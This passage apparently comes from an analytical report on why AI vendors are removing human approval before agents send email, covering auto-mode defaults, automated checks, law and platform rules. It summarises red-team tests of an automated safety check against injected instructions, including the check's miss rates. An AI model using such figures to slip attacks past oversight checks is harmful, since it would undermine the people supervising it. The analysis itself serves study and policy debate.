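The explanation fits the August change well, because Anthropic had tested its prompts and found that people missed most of the dangerous commands. It fits the October change less well, because Anthropic extended auto mode to most of its apps without publishing any measurement of how people review emails. Anthropic may have unpublished results for email. If it doesn't, it extended auto mode for some other reason, such as wanting one default everywhere or pressure from competitors.

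Better models could also explain the change, since an assistant that makes fewer mistakes needs less supervision. In that case the vendor with the most reliable model should loosen first, and others should wait until their models improve, even if they lose customers. The Trajectory Labs test is consistent with this. Without approvals, attacks succeeded about 200 times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Claude, and Anthropic loosened its email default while OpenAI apparently kept its own. The argument from competition doesn't predict which company goes first.

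The test covers only hidden instructions in programming and browser tasks. A model that ignores every malicious email can still confirm 40 pallets when the supplier wrote 14. OpenAI has since moved its always-on agents to GPT-6 Astra. Google moved Tasks to a newer model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, but Tasks still pauses for sensitive actions, so a better model doesn't automatically lead to fewer questions.

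If vendors are dropping prompts because automated checks do better, we would expect them to remove a prompt only where a check replaces it. Anthropic did this when it made auto mode the default and left "Skip all approvals" as an option users must choose. OpenClaw loosened its written rule for requested emails without adding a check on their content, as a developer would if users simply wanted fewer questions.

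The quality of the check also matters more to this explanation than the number of prompts it removes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked Anthropic's check with synthetic examples during a two-week pilot. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the strengthened check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. These results are good evidence that the check improved against deliberate attacks on coding sessions, but they don't show whether it would catch a curt reply or a wrong date.

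Customer behaviour partly supports this explanation. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included at least one blocked action. For those engineers, the realistic alternative to auto mode was no protection, so even a vendor with no competitors would have had a good reason to offer it.

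Several of these causes probably operate together, and competition could well decide the timing once a check is good enough to defend. If ChatGPT starts sending email without asking within a few months and OpenAI publishes test results for email, better checks or models are the more likely reason. If OpenAI makes the change without publishing such results, competition is the better explanation.

### What slows the change

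Companies that buy assistants for their staff have done the most so far to slow the loss of confirmation. In August Anthropic left auto mode off by default for Enterprise customers, to give administrators time to review it. If auto mode were simply safer, one might have expected the most cautious customers to want it first. But administrators can also speed up the loss of confirmation, as when Garner Health turned auto mode on for all 550 of its employees.

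Vendors also compete for these customers by reassuring them. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes doubts about the reliability and security of agents as a barrier to adoption. If a company won't buy an assistant until it can require approval, vendors have a commercial reason to keep the control, though only as an option for administrators. Individual subscribers don't have this bargaining power.

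The law mostly puts the risk on whoever uses the assistant. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, software acting for two parties can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. A user whose assistant accepts a supplier's price therefore can't count on escaping the deal by saying they never read the email. Similarly, in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its website's chatbot had given a passenger about bereavement fares.

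These rules give users a reason to keep confirmation on, but vendors have much less reason to keep it as the default because the customer usually bears the loss. Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that better safety methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI protect payments, where other powerful companies share the risk, more strictly than messages. According to TecnoAndroid, Google worked with Mastercard and Visa on Gemini's purchases, lets users set a spending limit, and requires either confirmation or advance authorisation before any payment. Android Authority reported in July that Spark would pause before paying for something in Chrome, but listed contacting landlords about bookmarked apartments among the chores the agent could take over. A disputed payment can cost a bank or a shop money, so those companies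 have an interest in whether a person approved it, while no company has a comparable stake in a tactless email.

Privacy law may slow the whole product's rollout. As of August, Google did not offer Spark in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and the free launch in November also left out Europe. Regulation is a plausible reason, but Google may also have started with easier markets.

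Platform rules do little to preserve confirmation for email. On iPhones, Apple's standard sheet for sending a text or email from another company's app requires the user to tap Send. An assistant avoids the sheet by sending through Gmail's servers, and Google's permission for sending doesn't depend on whether anyone approved the message. Google and Microsoft could in principle require proof of a human click before delivering an assistant's message. That would be a much stronger safeguard than any setting inside the assistant, but both companies also sell assistants.

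The public reaction to Claude's Gmail feature in August had no visible effect on the default. TechRadar published the objections on 19 August, and about nine weeks later Anthropic announced a default that would make unconfirmed sends more common. Vendors do seem to expect concern, since Google included its promise to ask in the Spark announcement, and Anthropic told users they controlled when Claude needed approval when it introduced sending.

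Some vendors keep the approval step, most clearly Fyxer and AssistantAI among inbox tools. Jotform's *How to Review AI-Generated Email Drafts Before Sending Them* (2025) describes a Gmail agent that only writes drafts, which users send from their own accounts. These products show that a draft-only assistant can find a market. However, Jotform's guide dates from August 2025, before the large assistants could send from Gmail, and none of these companies has published customer retention figures.

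Approval can also become optional. ConnectOnion's *gmail_plugin*, an add-on for developers who build their own agents, shows a preview and asks before sending any email. An agent built without the plugin probably sends email without asking. A developer in a hurry might never add it, and the agent's users might not know it exists.

No product in the table appears to have restored a confirmation after removing one. CX Assist, a support tool, came close by adding a mode that lets customers review replies before they are sent. The nearest complete example is the AI Village, where Sage first banned unsolicited email and later required staff approval for each first contact.

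Sage was in an unusually good position to reverse course because it ran every agent, could read every message and heard directly from the people who were angry. A vendor with millions of users hears mainly from its own customers, who are more likely to complain about confirmation prompts than about emails they never knew had gone wrong.
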